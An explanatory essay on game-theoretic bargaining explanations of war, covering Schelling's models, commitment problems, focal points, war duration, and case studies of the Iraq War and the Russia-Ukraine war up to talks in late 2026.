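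Schelling tested the idea with a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being taken by surprise −0.5. Each side has a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or a mistake, and P is the rival's probability. For a side in full control of itself, waiting is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − P). When P is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. When P is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2. The two are equal at P = 0.5, and attacking is better when P is higher.

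In this game, the two sides' fears of each other either add no danger or make war certain. If each side's probability of irrational attack is 40 percent, both can work out that neither has enough reason to strike first. Neither then needs to worry about what the other thinks it thinks, and the danger stays at 40 percent for each. If one side's probability rises above 50 percent, its rival will attack, and that side will foresee this and attack too.

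A side can sometimes make itself safer by giving up its ability to surprise the other. If each side's attack surprised the other only half the time, and otherwise ended as a simultaneous attack does, the limit would rise from 50 to 75 percent. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who put separate padlocks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

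*Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) explains that this result disappointed Schelling, who had been looking for a gradual rise in danger. He therefore built a second model, in the same paper as the first, using methods he had learned as a young economist for studying how national income and spending affect each other. The model drew on a worry of the time about bombers on alert. By late 1957 the American air force was keeping up to a third of its nuclear bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that a false radar signal could send both sides' bombers into the air, where each fleet would take the other as proof of an attack.

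A warning system can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. Making the system more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. If one side becomes more afraid of an attack and makes its system more sensitive, it also becomes more likely to attack by mistake. The other side now has more to fear and may make its own system more sensitive too.

Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 1 percent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 2 percent. If each side instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 10 percent. If each responds more than one for one, they never settle. In Schelling's terms, the balance is stable only if the product of the two sides' responses is less than 1.

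Wilson notes that neither side in this process anticipates how the other will respond, and each adjusts only to what it currently sees. In a 1989 article that Fearon cites, Powell argued that no spiral of this kind occurs between rational adversaries, and Schelling's first model supports the same conclusion. But Schelling found that two sides that understood each other's systems, but had to choose their settings without seeing the other's, could end up at the same dangerous levels. Both would be safer with less sensitive systems, but an agreement to use them would be hard to verify because the settings depend partly on instructions about how long to wait before treating an alarm as real.

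The original spiral can also occur among rational governments if they don't know each other's motives. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Suppose one government in ten will attack whatever happens. The others want peace, but each would lose 100 if it waited and its rival attacked. Each would also lose something by attacking, an amount that only it knows and that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With a 10 percent chance of attack, the expected loss from waiting is 10, so peaceful governments that would lose less than 10 by attacking also attack. This raises the chance of attack to 19 percent, so those that would lose less than 19 attack too, and so on until nearly all attack. If the loss from attacking ranged from 0 to 200 instead, the chance of attack would stop rising at about 18 percent.

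### How large must the advantage of striking first be?

Even two governments that know each other's motives and never make mistakes may be unable to keep the peace if striking first helps enough. Let f be the amount that attacking first adds to a side's chance of winning. A wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if B does. A prefers a peaceful share x to attacking only if x is larger than (p + f)(1 − d). B prefers its share, 1 − x, only if it is larger than (1 − p + f)(1 − d). No division satisfies both when

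2f(1 − d) > d.

With d at 0.2, this happens when f is above 0.125. If the sides are evenly matched and f is 0.15, each would win 65 percent of the time by attacking. A first strike is then worth 65 percent of $80, or $52, to each side, so together they want $104 out of $100. If f were 0.1, each would want $48, and any split that gives each side at least $48 would keep the peace.

The bargaining range still exists when f is 0.15. Only one side can strike first, so a war gives the two sides $80 between them on average, and both could do better by agreeing. But neither can commit to not attacking after agreeing. Powell shows that this is another case of his general condition. A side that keeps talking gives its rival a chance to strike, which moves the rival's probability of winning from p − f to p + f. Delay therefore shifts power by 2f, and war follows if that shift is larger than the surplus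 from peace.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large. In July 1914, European leaders seem to have held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they did not reason that one side would want to attack whatever settlement they reached. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Military leaders' concern about moving first came late in the crisis and competed with the political disadvantage of looking like the aggressor. Fearon thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable settlements, making secrets or hard bargaining more likely to prevent a deal.

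An "offensive advantage" can also mean only that a state suffers smaller losses when it attacks than when it defends. The bargaining range then narrows, but the gunslingers' problem does not arise. The term can also mean that new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, and stalemate less so. Governments that care mainly about survival may then be less willing to fight.

### Land that makes its owner stronger

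Sometimes the concession itself shifts power. The Golan Heights, which overlook northern Israel, are valuable partly because they help whoever holds them fight the next war. Powell gives Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 as another example. A state might be willing to give up such land once, but its rival would then be stronger and could demand more.

Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. In one version of their example, B holds 10 percent of a territory. Its chance of winning a war is 50 percent plus 0.4 times its share, so it is now 54 percent. Each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory by fighting. B's payoff from war is therefore 44 percent of the territory, far more than it has, and A's is 36 percent. To avoid war, A would let B have up to 64 percent. But with 64 percent, B would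 have about a 76 percent chance of winning and would still prefer to fight. B would be satisfied only with about 67 percent, and A would rather fight than keep the remaining 33.

In a 1996 paper that Powell discusses, Fearon found that a concession of this kind need not lead to war if the land can change hands in small pieces and each piece changes the odds only slightly. Suppose that A and B in the example bargain every year and value next year at 90 percent of this one, and that war is as bad as losing a tenth of all future benefits. A can raise B's share from 10 to 17 percent, then to 24, then to 29, gradually approaching 67. At every step, B does as well by accepting the next piece as by fighting. A ends up with the 33 percent that it would have refused to accept at once, but it has most of the land in the early years and avoids a war.

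This solution requires B to keep the peace for at least a short time after receiving each piece. If B could use its new strength immediately, it would do better to attack. Baliga and Sjöström point out that B would not need to promise peace if its new strength came with a delay, for example if B needed a year to turn new land into military power.

Gradual concessions can fail when the next piece of land is a mountain pass or river crossing that greatly improves its owner's chances of winning a war. In Fearon's version, any sudden jump in those chances can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell traces part of this result to the assumption that war causes a one-time loss, which becomes negligible compared with an endless future. If war instead permanently destroys a share d of the benefits, and the state giving up land also makes the offers, the jump must exceed d/(1 − d) to cause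 war, or 25 percentage points when d is 0.2. If the state demanding the land makes the offers, a jump of any size can still cause war. Which version is closer to the truth matters because most borders have rivers and ridges near them.

Fearon suggests that the Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union was partly a conflict of this kind. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states. Stalin could not bind himself to stop there, and the two countries fought a destructive war that both clearly wished to avoid. It isn't obvious that such small islands would have changed the military odds enough for the model to predict war, though the Finns' distrust is easy to understand. Fearon also thinks private information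 hindered the negotiations.

### Why not toss a coin?

Powell compares the weighted coin toss, his alternative to fighting over an indivisible prize, to binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute will prefer arbitration to court if it is cheaper and gives each firm about the same chance of winning as it would have in court. But the arrangement is useless if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court anyway.

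A state that loses the toss can still fight rather than accept the result. In the first $100 example, the loser would get nothing from the toss, but its army would be intact and fighting would still be worth $30 to it. War also gives the prize to one side at random, but it can leave the loser unable to fight again.

Powell assumes that governments care only about who gets the prize and what it costs when he treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem. Baliga and Sjöström mention disputes over sacred places, where the political scientist Ron Hassner argues that neither side will accept less than complete victory. Pride or ideology may rule out a coin toss for the prize as well as a compromise. A government that would be ashamed to gamble for a holy city might prefer war even if the result could be enforced. Powell's argument does not cover this case, because the bargaining range may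 really be empty.

### War to end the cost of deterrence

In each of these cases power shifts, or would shift if one side held back. Powell describes another commitment problem that can arise even when the balance of power is steady. Most models of war treat peace as free, but states have to pay for the forces that deter an attack. If this spending would otherwise go on forever, a government may prefer to fight one war that might end it.

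Suppose two equal states each have an income of $50 a year and must spend $12 of it on arms to deter the other. Peace leaves each with $38. War would permanently destroy a fifth of their combined $100, and the winner would control the remaining $80 and no longer need an army. With an even chance of winning, each can expect $40 a year from war. If they are patient enough to disregard the cost of the first year, both prefer to fight. If deterrence cost only $8 each, peace would leave each with $42 and both would prefer it.

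In general, at least one of two patient states prefers war when war would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two together spend on deterrence. War is attractive in more cases if a side can improve its odds by rearming for an attack before its rival responds. Both states would be better off if they disarmed and kept $50 each, but neither can commit to not rearming. Baliga and Sjöström note that an unspoken arms-control agreement may solve the problem if the relationship has no fixed end, because each side can refrain from rearming for as long as the other does.

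President Eisenhower considered this reason for war in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. In a letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, he wrote that the United States would have to be ready at all times to inflict greater damage than it could suffer. He believed this would deter an attack, but feared that if the expense had to continue indefinitely, it "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the most favourable moment. The United States went on paying for deterrence instead, and as the Soviet arsenal grew, the destruction a war would cause soon far outweighed anything either side could save by winning.

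## Why are some wars kept limited, and why do others last for years?

Two states at war still have reasons to bargain, because both would gain by ending the fighting and, until then, both may gain by keeping certain weapons, targets or countries out of it. A limited war is one in which the enemies hold back in this way. Agreeing on limits is hard because enemies may be unable to talk, may refuse for fear of seeming eager to give in, or may not believe what they hear. In 1957 Schelling asked how enemies could agree on limits without talking, and his answer became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

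### Focal points

Suppose a couple lose each other in a department store without having arranged where to meet. Each is trying to predict where the other will go, so they need a place obvious enough that each is sure the other will think of it too. Such a place is a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for each party to expect the other to expect it.

Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on an informal sample of people, who succeeded only if their answers matched. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet someone in New York City without an agreed place or time, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. A landmark on a map had to be unique as well as prominent. If the map had many houses and one crossroads, people went to the crossroads, and if it had one house and many crossroads, most went to the house.

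People could often coordinate even when their interests differed. In one game, A got $3 and B got $2 if both chose heads, and the reverse if both chose tails. If they chose differently, neither got anything. Of the 22 people who played B, 15 chose heads, although they would have earned more if both players had chosen tails. This was sensible because 16 of the 22 people who played A also chose heads, so a B would earn $1.45 on average from heads and only $0.82 from tails. In another game, two people separately wrote down how much of $100 they claimed, and both got nothing if the claims added up to more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50.

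The way someone describes a problem can change its focal point. Schelling told players with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without talking. Most divided it in proportion to their incomes, so the richer player paid $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most players divided the tax equally.

Schelling thought that focal points also influence negotiators who can talk, because a side that could still concede more needs a reason to stop. A negotiator who comes down from 60 percent to 50 can hold there, but if he comes down to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. When governments shared the cost of the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, they considered many formulas and settled on 1 percent of each country's national product. The evidence for this claim is weaker than for the silent games. Negotiators may agree to an even split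 because it seems fair, and governments may have chosen the 1 percent formula because the United States had favoured it.

### The limits in Korea

In one of Schelling's games, two commanders each chose a line on a map for their troops to occupy. The troops would clash if the lines overlapped or left a gap. Of the 22 people who commanded one of the forces, 14 chose the river. Nearly all the people on either side who avoided the river drew different lines from one another, so almost any two of them would have fought.

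Schelling saw similar limits in the Korean War, which began in June 1950. The water around most of Korea and the river along its main northern border formed natural boundaries. The 38th parallel, which had divided the country before the war, gave both sides an obvious place to stop, and the main alternative was the peninsula's narrow "waist". The United States used no nuclear weapons. This limit needed no explanation, whereas a rule that allowed small weapons, or only certain targets, would have left each side guessing about the details. Schelling explained the absence of poison gas from the Second World War in the same way. He also noted that the United States had helped the French in Indochina with equipment but not with people. Sending even a few soldiers would have made it hard to convince anyone that more would not follow.

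Governments could make such limits more likely by agreeing beforehand on ways to communicate or on a mediator. But a government may refuse to discuss limits because it wants its enemy to fear an unlimited war. In Schelling's example, the United States would be more willing to answer a local attack with nuclear weapons if it expected the exchange to stay limited, so the Soviet Union might avoid discussing limits. Even then, a statement by one side may be enough to establish a limit. Suppose two people are in a plane, and one remarks that if he ever had to find someone on the ground, he would head for the highest hill. If they later have to parachute out separately, the other will probably head for the highest hill too, even if he hates climbing.

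This theory is easier to apply after a war than before it, because a map has many conspicuous features and whichever one the armies stop at will look like the focal point. Schelling claimed only to show where to look for limits, not how likely they were. Fear of retaliation may explain why enemies hold back at all, while focal points explain why they stop at a particular line.

A limited war can last for years. In Korea, armistice talks began in July 1951, after a year of fighting, and took two more years. *Words of War*, a book about wartime negotiation, describes how the talks broke down in October 1952 over what to do with prisoners of war and resumed the following April. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine cites the prisoner dispute as a difficulty for Schelling's view of limited war, because both sides treated the issue as non-negotiable while they bargained over most others. They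 eventually settled it, so their positions were not completely fixed, but focal points don't explain why the settlement took so long.

### Learning by fighting

In Fearon's model of private information, state A makes one demand, and if state B refuses, a single random draw decides who wins the war. From about 2000, the political scientists R. Harrison Wagner, Darren Filson, Suzanne Werner, Slantchev and Powell developed models in which states can keep bargaining while they fight, and can settle once they have learned enough about each other.

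Battles are one way for the two sides to learn which is stronger. Suppose the stronger of two armies wins 70 percent of battles and would eventually win the whole $100 in dispute. Each side begins 80 percent sure that its own army is stronger, and at any point, fighting to the end would cost each side another $20. Each therefore expects to gain $60 from fighting, and will accept no less, so no division of the $100 satisfies both. If A loses a battle, the two sides still want about $113 in total. If A loses a second, its confidence falls to 42 percent and B's rises to 96 percent. A will now accept about $22 and B about $76, which together come to less than $100, so a settlement is possible.

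In this example, neither side considers what the other's stubbornness implies. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, attributes a similar view to Blainey, in which each side thinks its own offers are serious and the other's are not, until fighting makes their expectations realistic. Fully rational sides would also learn from each other's offers. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, found that offers and refusals can reveal more than battles do, even though a side can use offers, but not battles, to mislead.

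A refusal is informative if it costs one kind of opponent more than another. Suppose A and B are equally strong, but A doesn't know how resolute B is. An all-out war over the $100 would cost A $30. It would cost a resolute B $10 and a less resolute B $20, so the resolute B would accept $40 to avoid it and the less resolute B would accept $30. A can make one offer now and, if B refuses, another after a month of limited fighting. If B refuses both, all-out war follows. The month of fighting would cost A and a resolute B $2 each, and a less resolute B $8. A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is less resolute.

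If the first offer fails, A will offer $40 at the end of the month. Offering $30 would save A $10 if B accepted, but it would risk an all-out war that is worth only $20 to A. After the cost of the month's fighting, a less resolute B that waited for the $40 would end up with $32, and a resolute B with $38. A can therefore begin by offering slightly more than $32. The less resolute B accepts immediately, while the resolute B refuses, fights for a month and then accepts $40.

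A can expect about $64 with this strategy. Offering $38 at the start would have avoided any fighting but left A with only $62, so A accepts a 40 percent chance of a month's war in the hope of better terms. Game theorists call this screening. Powell explains that a state makes increasingly generous offers, and the opponents with the least to gain from fighting settle first.

### Why learning can take years

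Most wars between states are short. Powell reports that the 78 interstate wars fought from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and that 13 of them, or 17 percent, lasted three years or more. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, counts 103 wars since the time of Napoleon, averaging 419 days. The median was 120 days, and the average is higher because a few wars were very long. Civil wars tend to last much longer. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 continued for at least five years.

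Powell's objection that secrets cannot explain such long wars comes from Fearon's work on insurgencies. The objection applies to only a minority of wars between states, but that minority includes the deadliest ones. Weisiger finds that the 10 percent of wars that were both long and intense caused 86 percent of all battle deaths.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect quick learning. In the example of rising offers, A has to wait a month to improve its offer. If A could improve it the next day, a less resolute B would lose only about 27 cents by waiting, so A would have to offer nearly $40 immediately, and the fighting would last a day at most. Models of buyers and sellers who can make frequent offers usually predict quick agreement for similar reasons.

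In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) show that if the private information is about military capability, a war can last quite a long time under reasonable assumptions, even when the sides can make offers often. In their model, the chance that a continuing war will end in a settlement falls at first and later rises. The model weakens the claim that a long war must have a cause other than private information, but it doesn't show that such information prolonged any particular war.

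In *Slow to Learn*, Spaniel and Bils consider uncertainty about how much a side wants to conquer its enemy. Screening worked in the example because waiting hurt a less resolute B more than a resolute one. If two kinds of opponent differ only in their desire for conquest, delay hurts both equally, so their refusals do not fully reveal which kind they are, and wars in this model last longer.

Enemies also make offers much less often than many of these models assume. *Words of War* covers 92 wars from 1823 to 2003 and finds negotiations on only 17 percent of the days. About a quarter of the 189 periods of negotiation ended the war. Talks that the enemies sought themselves succeeded 34 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for talks that resulted mainly from outside pressure. A theory in which enemies learn through offers therefore has to explain why they spend so much of a war without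 making any.

### When learning is not enough

A state that fights because it fears becoming weaker may keep fighting even after it learns more about its enemy, because it may still expect the enemy to grow stronger and demand more. Weisiger argues that commitment problems of this kind cause the longest and deadliest wars. Since nobody can directly measure leaders' fear of decline, he instead measured how the two sides' relative power changed over the ten years before a war. His index of power combines a country's troop numbers, military spending, population, urban population, steel production and energy use.

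Weisiger then compared wars that followed small shifts in power with wars that followed large ones, allowing for other influences such as terrain.

| Predicted outcome | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | Under two months | About six months |
| Lasts more than a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| More than 100,000 battle deaths | Well under 1% | About 10% |
| Ends in conquest | Just over 5% | More than half |

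These differences are large, but past shifts in power are only a rough measure of fear about the future. Weisiger acknowledges that his measure misses the Crimean War, in which Britain feared that Russia was about to gain Constantinople. It also gives a high score to the war between Vietnam and Cambodia, although there is no clear evidence that either side feared decline. The relationship is statistically significant only when the analysis controls for other influences on how long wars last.

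The same data give some support to the theory of learning. When power had shifted little, wars with more intense fighting tended to settle sooner, as one would expect if battles reveal information. After a large shift, intense wars took especially long to settle. *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) adds that settlement becomes more likely as total fighting increases, but not after a brief surge, which suggests that leaders need sustained fighting to change their minds.

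Shannon, Morey and Boehmke, in *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, provide indirect evidence about how to shorten conflicts. They studied military disputes between 1950 and 2000, many of which were much smaller than wars. Disputes were shorter when the two states belonged to more of the same international organisations. Organisations designed to ease commitment problems shortened disputes, while those that could only supply information made no difference. This fits the view that enemies often need more help trusting a settlement than finding one.

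### Fighting for total victory

A state that doesn't trust its enemy to keep any agreement may try to make the enemy unable to break one. In *How Wars End* (2009), Reiter argued that this can lead a state to hold out for complete victory even when the war is going badly. Such a state may raise its demands while its chances of winning fall, which is the opposite of what the models of learning predict.

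Weisiger argues that a government tends to refuse all negotiation when a declining state has attacked it in a preventive war over a threat that does not exist. The victim knows it had no hostile plans and concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature. Believing that no treaty could restrain such an enemy, it demands unconditional surrender and often wants to remake the enemy's government or society.

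The Paraguayan War of the 1860s is one of Weisiger's main examples. Paraguay feared the growing power of Brazil and Argentina and attacked both. He concludes that Paraguay had good reason to fear Argentina but was mistaken about Brazil. Argentina remained willing to negotiate, while Brazil refused. The war probably killed more than half of Paraguay's population. Comparing the two allies is useful because they fought the same enemy, but the explanation depends on a historian's judgement about which of Paraguay's fears were justified.

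Domestic politics may also keep a losing government in a war. The political scientist Hein Goemans argued that leaders of partly democratic states are especially reluctant to settle because they risk prison, exile or death after even a modest defeat, so they may gamble on a victory that could save them. Weisiger tested this claim and found no support for it. Partly democratic states that were losing fought for about as long as losing autocracies, while losing democracies tended to have shorter wars.

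A country that is losing a war may instead end it after a new leader takes power. *Learning from the Battlefield* found that leaders with no political ties to the one in power when the war began are more likely to take office when the war is going badly, especially in autocracies. They are also more likely to end the war.

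## Which of these causes explains particular wars?

Scholars can usually fit more than one of these explanations to the same war. A government that attacks may have misjudged its enemy, feared that the enemy would grow stronger, and wanted more than the enemy would ever concede. To separate these causes, a historian needs to know which offers each side made and refused, how leaders rated their chances at the time, and what changes in power they expected.

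| Explanation | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Private information | The sides' estimates differed, and the attacker would have asked for less if it had known what its enemy knew |
| Shifting power | The attacker expected to be weaker later and refused good terms because it thought they would not last |
| Hidden arming | The attacker could not tell whether its rival was building a weapon, and better inspections made it readier to wait |
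| No bargaining range | The attacker refused terms that met its stated fears, even when it had reason to trust them |

Even complete records may not show why one crisis led to war and a similar one did not. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the conditions thought to cause war must also exist between states that don't fight. If a visible sign distinguished the crises heading for war, governments could see it too and would adjust their demands. This limits how well anyone can use private information to predict war. It matters less for commitment problems, because two governments may both see a war coming and still be unable to prevent it.

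### Iraq, 2003

The United States invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, saying that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological weapons). After the invasion it became clear that he had no such weapons and no consistent programme to build them.

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, concluded that the theory explained only part of the Iraq War. He accepted that there was a commitment problem, but thought that two things outside the theory had made it impossible to solve. The Bush administration believed Saddam was uniquely evil, and Saddam could not send a clear signal to several audiences at once. He needed to convince Washington that he had disarmed, but he also wanted Iran and his opponents at home to suspect he hadn't. Lake gave private information little weight, because in his view each government had deceived itself. He added that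 the theory left out domestic interest groups and the cost of governing Iraq after the war.

Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, answered that rational governments could have fought this war without any of these additions. Their argument rests on the model in their article *Known Unknowns* (published in print in 2014). Most earlier models treat a shift in power as something that simply happens. In this one, a state chooses whether to arm, pays for it immediately and becomes stronger only later, so its rival has time to attack first. If the rival can see everything, there is no war, however large the possible shift, because the state knows that trying to arm would bring an attack and so doesn't try. War becomes possible when the rival might miss the attempt.

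A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would cost the United States 100 and a preventive war would cost it 20. The United States attacks if it discovers a programme. If it discovers nothing, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of a hidden programme is above 20/100, or 20 percent. For Iraq, the weapon is worth 60, a programme costs 5 and an invasion costs 40. Let s be the probability that the United States discovers a programme. If it never attacks without evidence, arming is worth

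60(1 − s) − 40s − 5 = 55 − 100s

to Iraq. When s is above 0.55, arming doesn't pay and there is peace.

Now suppose s is only 0.5. Iraq would gain 5 on average by arming, so the United States can't assume that Iraq hasn't armed. But if the United States always attacked, Iraq would have no reason to pay for a programme, and the attack would be pointless. In equilibrium, Iraq arms one time in three, and the United States attacks half the time when it discovers nothing. War occurs 58 percent of the time, and in more than half of these wars Iraq had no programme. If s falls to 0.3, war occurs 85 percent of the time.

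Inspectors can help even if they find nothing. If they closed off the easiest sites and raised the cost of a programme from 5 to 12, Iraq would no longer gain by arming when s is 0.5.

Debs and Monteiro use the model to explain why the Iraq War came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. American leaders had lost confidence that their intelligence services would detect a threat in time, and they worried that Iraq might pass a weapon to terrorists. If that worry raised the loss they attached to an Iraqi weapon from 100 to 2,000, a suspicion of 1 percent would justify war. Debs and Monteiro see the invasion as an application of Vice President Dick Cheney's reported "one percent doctrine", under which the government should treat unlikely disasters as certain.

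The model also explains why the United States did not attack North Korea, which really did have a nuclear programme. North Korea could do terrible damage with conventional weapons, and the United States had few options against it even before North Korea had a bomb. If the losses from a war would be 150 and the losses from North Korea getting the weapon only 100, even proof of a programme would not justify an attack. Lake agrees with this comparison and with the effect of 2001 on the timing.

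Lake disagrees with Debs and Monteiro about what American officials believed. He replied to them that everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing WMD, so uncertainty could not have caused the war. The puzzle was then why Saddam did not give in when invasion was almost certain. Debs and Monteiro think that officials were unsure and could not rule out a present or future programme. They add that Saddam's choice was risky but not irrational, because he hoped that Russia or France would prevent the invasion, or that American casualties would turn the public against it.

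Washington's response to the inspections is probably the best available test of whether uncertainty caused the war. In September 2002 Iraq agreed to readmit United Nations inspectors for the first time in nearly four years. If uncertainty was the cause, clean reports should have made Washington more willing to wait. Lake argues that the United States clearly intended to attack by that autumn, before the inspectors could have reported much. Debs and Monteiro reply that the inspections gave ambiguous results and that nobody could prove a negative. But if no finding could have reassured Washington, better information would not have prevented the war, and the cause looks more like an ordinary commitment problem. Fearon leans this way, writing that a belief that deals with Saddam over nuclear weapons could not be enforced worked against a negotiated solution.

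Iraq also had reason to doubt that a deal would hold. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on the earlier efforts to disarm Iraq, describes how Saddam destroyed his chemical and biological stocks after the 1991 Gulf War and accepted monitoring. But he publicly admitted only what other governments already knew. Those governments did not realise how much they had achieved and kept increasing the pressure until Iraq stopped cooperating.

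Other critics question whether WMD motivated the invasion. Butt (2019) points out that WMD formed the main part of the public case for war, but that this does not show they mattered to the administration. An article in Washington Monthly objects that the plan from the start included occupying and democratising Iraq, which a model of a strike against a weapons programme doesn't explain. Debs and Monteiro concede that the motive is open to debate, but claim that their theory shows why war became more likely after 2001, and more likely against Iraq than against North Korea. The theory does imply that a rational state should not launch a preventive war if it can reliably detect any attempt to arm, or if the war would harm it more than the weapon would. But showing that a rational government could have invaded Iraq does not explain why the Bush administration did.

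### Russia and Ukraine

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. *Information problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (İdrisoğlu and Spaniel, 2024) is the most direct application of the private-information explanation. Chronic problems between Russia's civilian leaders and its armed forces had left the army unprepared and the Kremlin unaware of it. Ukraine had reports of these problems and knew its own resolve. Lacking this information, the Kremlin demanded more than Ukraine would concede. Ukraine could hardly have corrected Russia's leaders, because they had no reason to believe an enemy who told them that their army was weak.

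Rosa and Benati (2025), in *The Alliance Dilemma and the Onset of War*, think Russia's more important mistake was about the West. Their model has three players: Russia, Ukraine, and the United States and NATO acting as one. In 2014 each player's best choice did not depend on what the others did. Russia attacked, the West did not help, and Ukraine gave up Crimea but survived as an independent state. By 2022 Russia wanted a government in Kyiv that would obey it. Ukraine would fight for its survival whatever happened, so the outcome depended on the other two.

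Suppose an invasion is worth 40 to Russia if the West gives Ukraine little help, and −60 if it gives a lot. Russia will invade if it thinks the chance of strong support is below 40 percent. The West would rather help Ukraine than abandon it to an invasion, but a firm promise might antagonise Russia or make Ukraine reckless. If Russia were sure of strong support, it would stay out, and the West would then prefer not to have made the promise. Without the promise, Russia would invade. In the only equilibrium, each side leaves the other unsure what it will do.

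In this equilibrium, a harsher punishment does not make an invasion less likely. If Russia's loss from strong support were 120 instead of 60, a 25 percent chance of support would be enough to leave Russia indifferent between invading and staying out, so the West would give it less often. This result depends on both sides choosing at the same time. If the West could have committed itself to strong support first, and Russia had seen it, Russia would have stayed out. Rosa and Benati conclude that Russia underestimated the chance of Western intervention, which is again a problem of private information.

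The shifting-power explanation starts with what Russia expected to happen to Ukraine. According to an analysis published by Russia Matters, Putin saw growing threats to Russia's interests, including Ukraine's "escape" to a hostile camp. He may also have thought he had no other means left, and he seriously overestimated his chances of success. NATO had never begun a genuine discussion of Ukraine's membership, as Rosa and Benati note, so if Russia feared a sudden shift in power, the source of that shift is not obvious.

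Both explanations can apply to the same war, because overconfidence can turn a mild fear of decline into a reason to fight. Under Powell's condition for very patient states, if the Kremlin expected a quick campaign that would destroy only 5 percent of the prize, a shift of just over 5 percentage points in the probability of winning would be enough to give it a reason for war. If it had expected the campaign to destroy 30 percent, the shift would have had to exceed 43 points.

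Several writers doubt that bargaining could have prevented the war in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, holds that Putin had decided on war by late 2021 and that no diplomatic offer would have satisfied him. CDDRL's *Putin's Imperial Beliefs and Ambitions Explain the Russian Invasion* attributes the war to his imperial aims and rejects the claim that the prospect of Ukraine joining NATO caused it. Rosa and Benati add that a state with unlimited aims may even hope its demands will be refused, so that it can fight. The main Russian advance was towards Kyiv, which is hard to reconcile with a limited dispute over eastern Ukraine.

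Large aims do not by themselves remove the bargaining range, since war is still costly. But there was little room for compromise if Putin saw no value in anything less than control of Ukraine, or if he wanted the war itself as a lesson to other former Soviet republics. His response to an offer of Ukrainian neutrality, with guarantees he had reason to trust, would be good evidence of his motive. Accepting it would suggest that he feared a shift in power, and refusing it would suggest that he wanted control.

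The fighting since 2022 also suggests that misjudged strength explains how the war in Ukraine began better than why it has lasted. If misjudgement had been the only cause, Russia's failure to win quickly should have reduced its demands. Instead, it declared the annexation of four Ukrainian regions that autumn, as an article in Small Wars Journal recounts. Before the invasion, Russian diplomats had demanded that NATO withdraw its military assets from the fourteen countries that had joined since 1997, according to *Orthodoxy, Empire and Security*. *Russia demands talks on crippling NATO before Ukraine ceasefire* (YAC News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia still wanted to discuss NATO's return to its 1997 positions before any ceasefire. These public demands may, however, be only opening positions.

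Distrust is a more likely reason for the length of the war in Ukraine. The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which were supposed to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine, failed partly because neither side could bind itself to carry them out. Outside guarantees might solve this problem, but only if the guarantors would act on them.

The negotiations in late 2026 deal directly with this question. Talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States resumed in Abu Dhabi on 10 November after a nine-month break, according to Soha's *Bế tắc trong xung đột Nga* (2026). UA.News' *Putin agreed to security guarantees for Ukraine based on the NATO model* (2026) relays a Washington Post column in which a source close to the talks said Putin had privately accepted guarantees similar to NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, provided that NATO kept its troops and bases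 out of Ukraine. Under the American proposal, Russia would pull its forces back from the border, and NATO would send troops immediately if Russia attacked again. Negotiators were reportedly also discussing lifting sanctions, which would return automatically if Russia massed its forces for another invasion.

Automatic sanctions resemble the house buyer's forfeit, because Russia would lose something by breaking its word without anyone having to make a new decision. Sending troops, by contrast, would require governments to choose war with Russia after it had broken its word. With the payoffs above, the guarantee would deter Russia only if Russia thought the chance of a strong response was at least 40 percent. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, has also publicly rejected any "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine.

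Territory is the other obstacle. Putin demands all of the Donbas region, which his army has failed to conquer in over four years, and Ukraine refuses. According to Antena 3's *Putin a acceptat, în privat, ca Ucraina să primească garanții de securitate*, President Zelensky said the Americans had raised the idea of NATO membership in return for the region. He said he would hold a referendum on a package that included security guarantees, money for reconstruction and no limit on the size of Ukraine's army.

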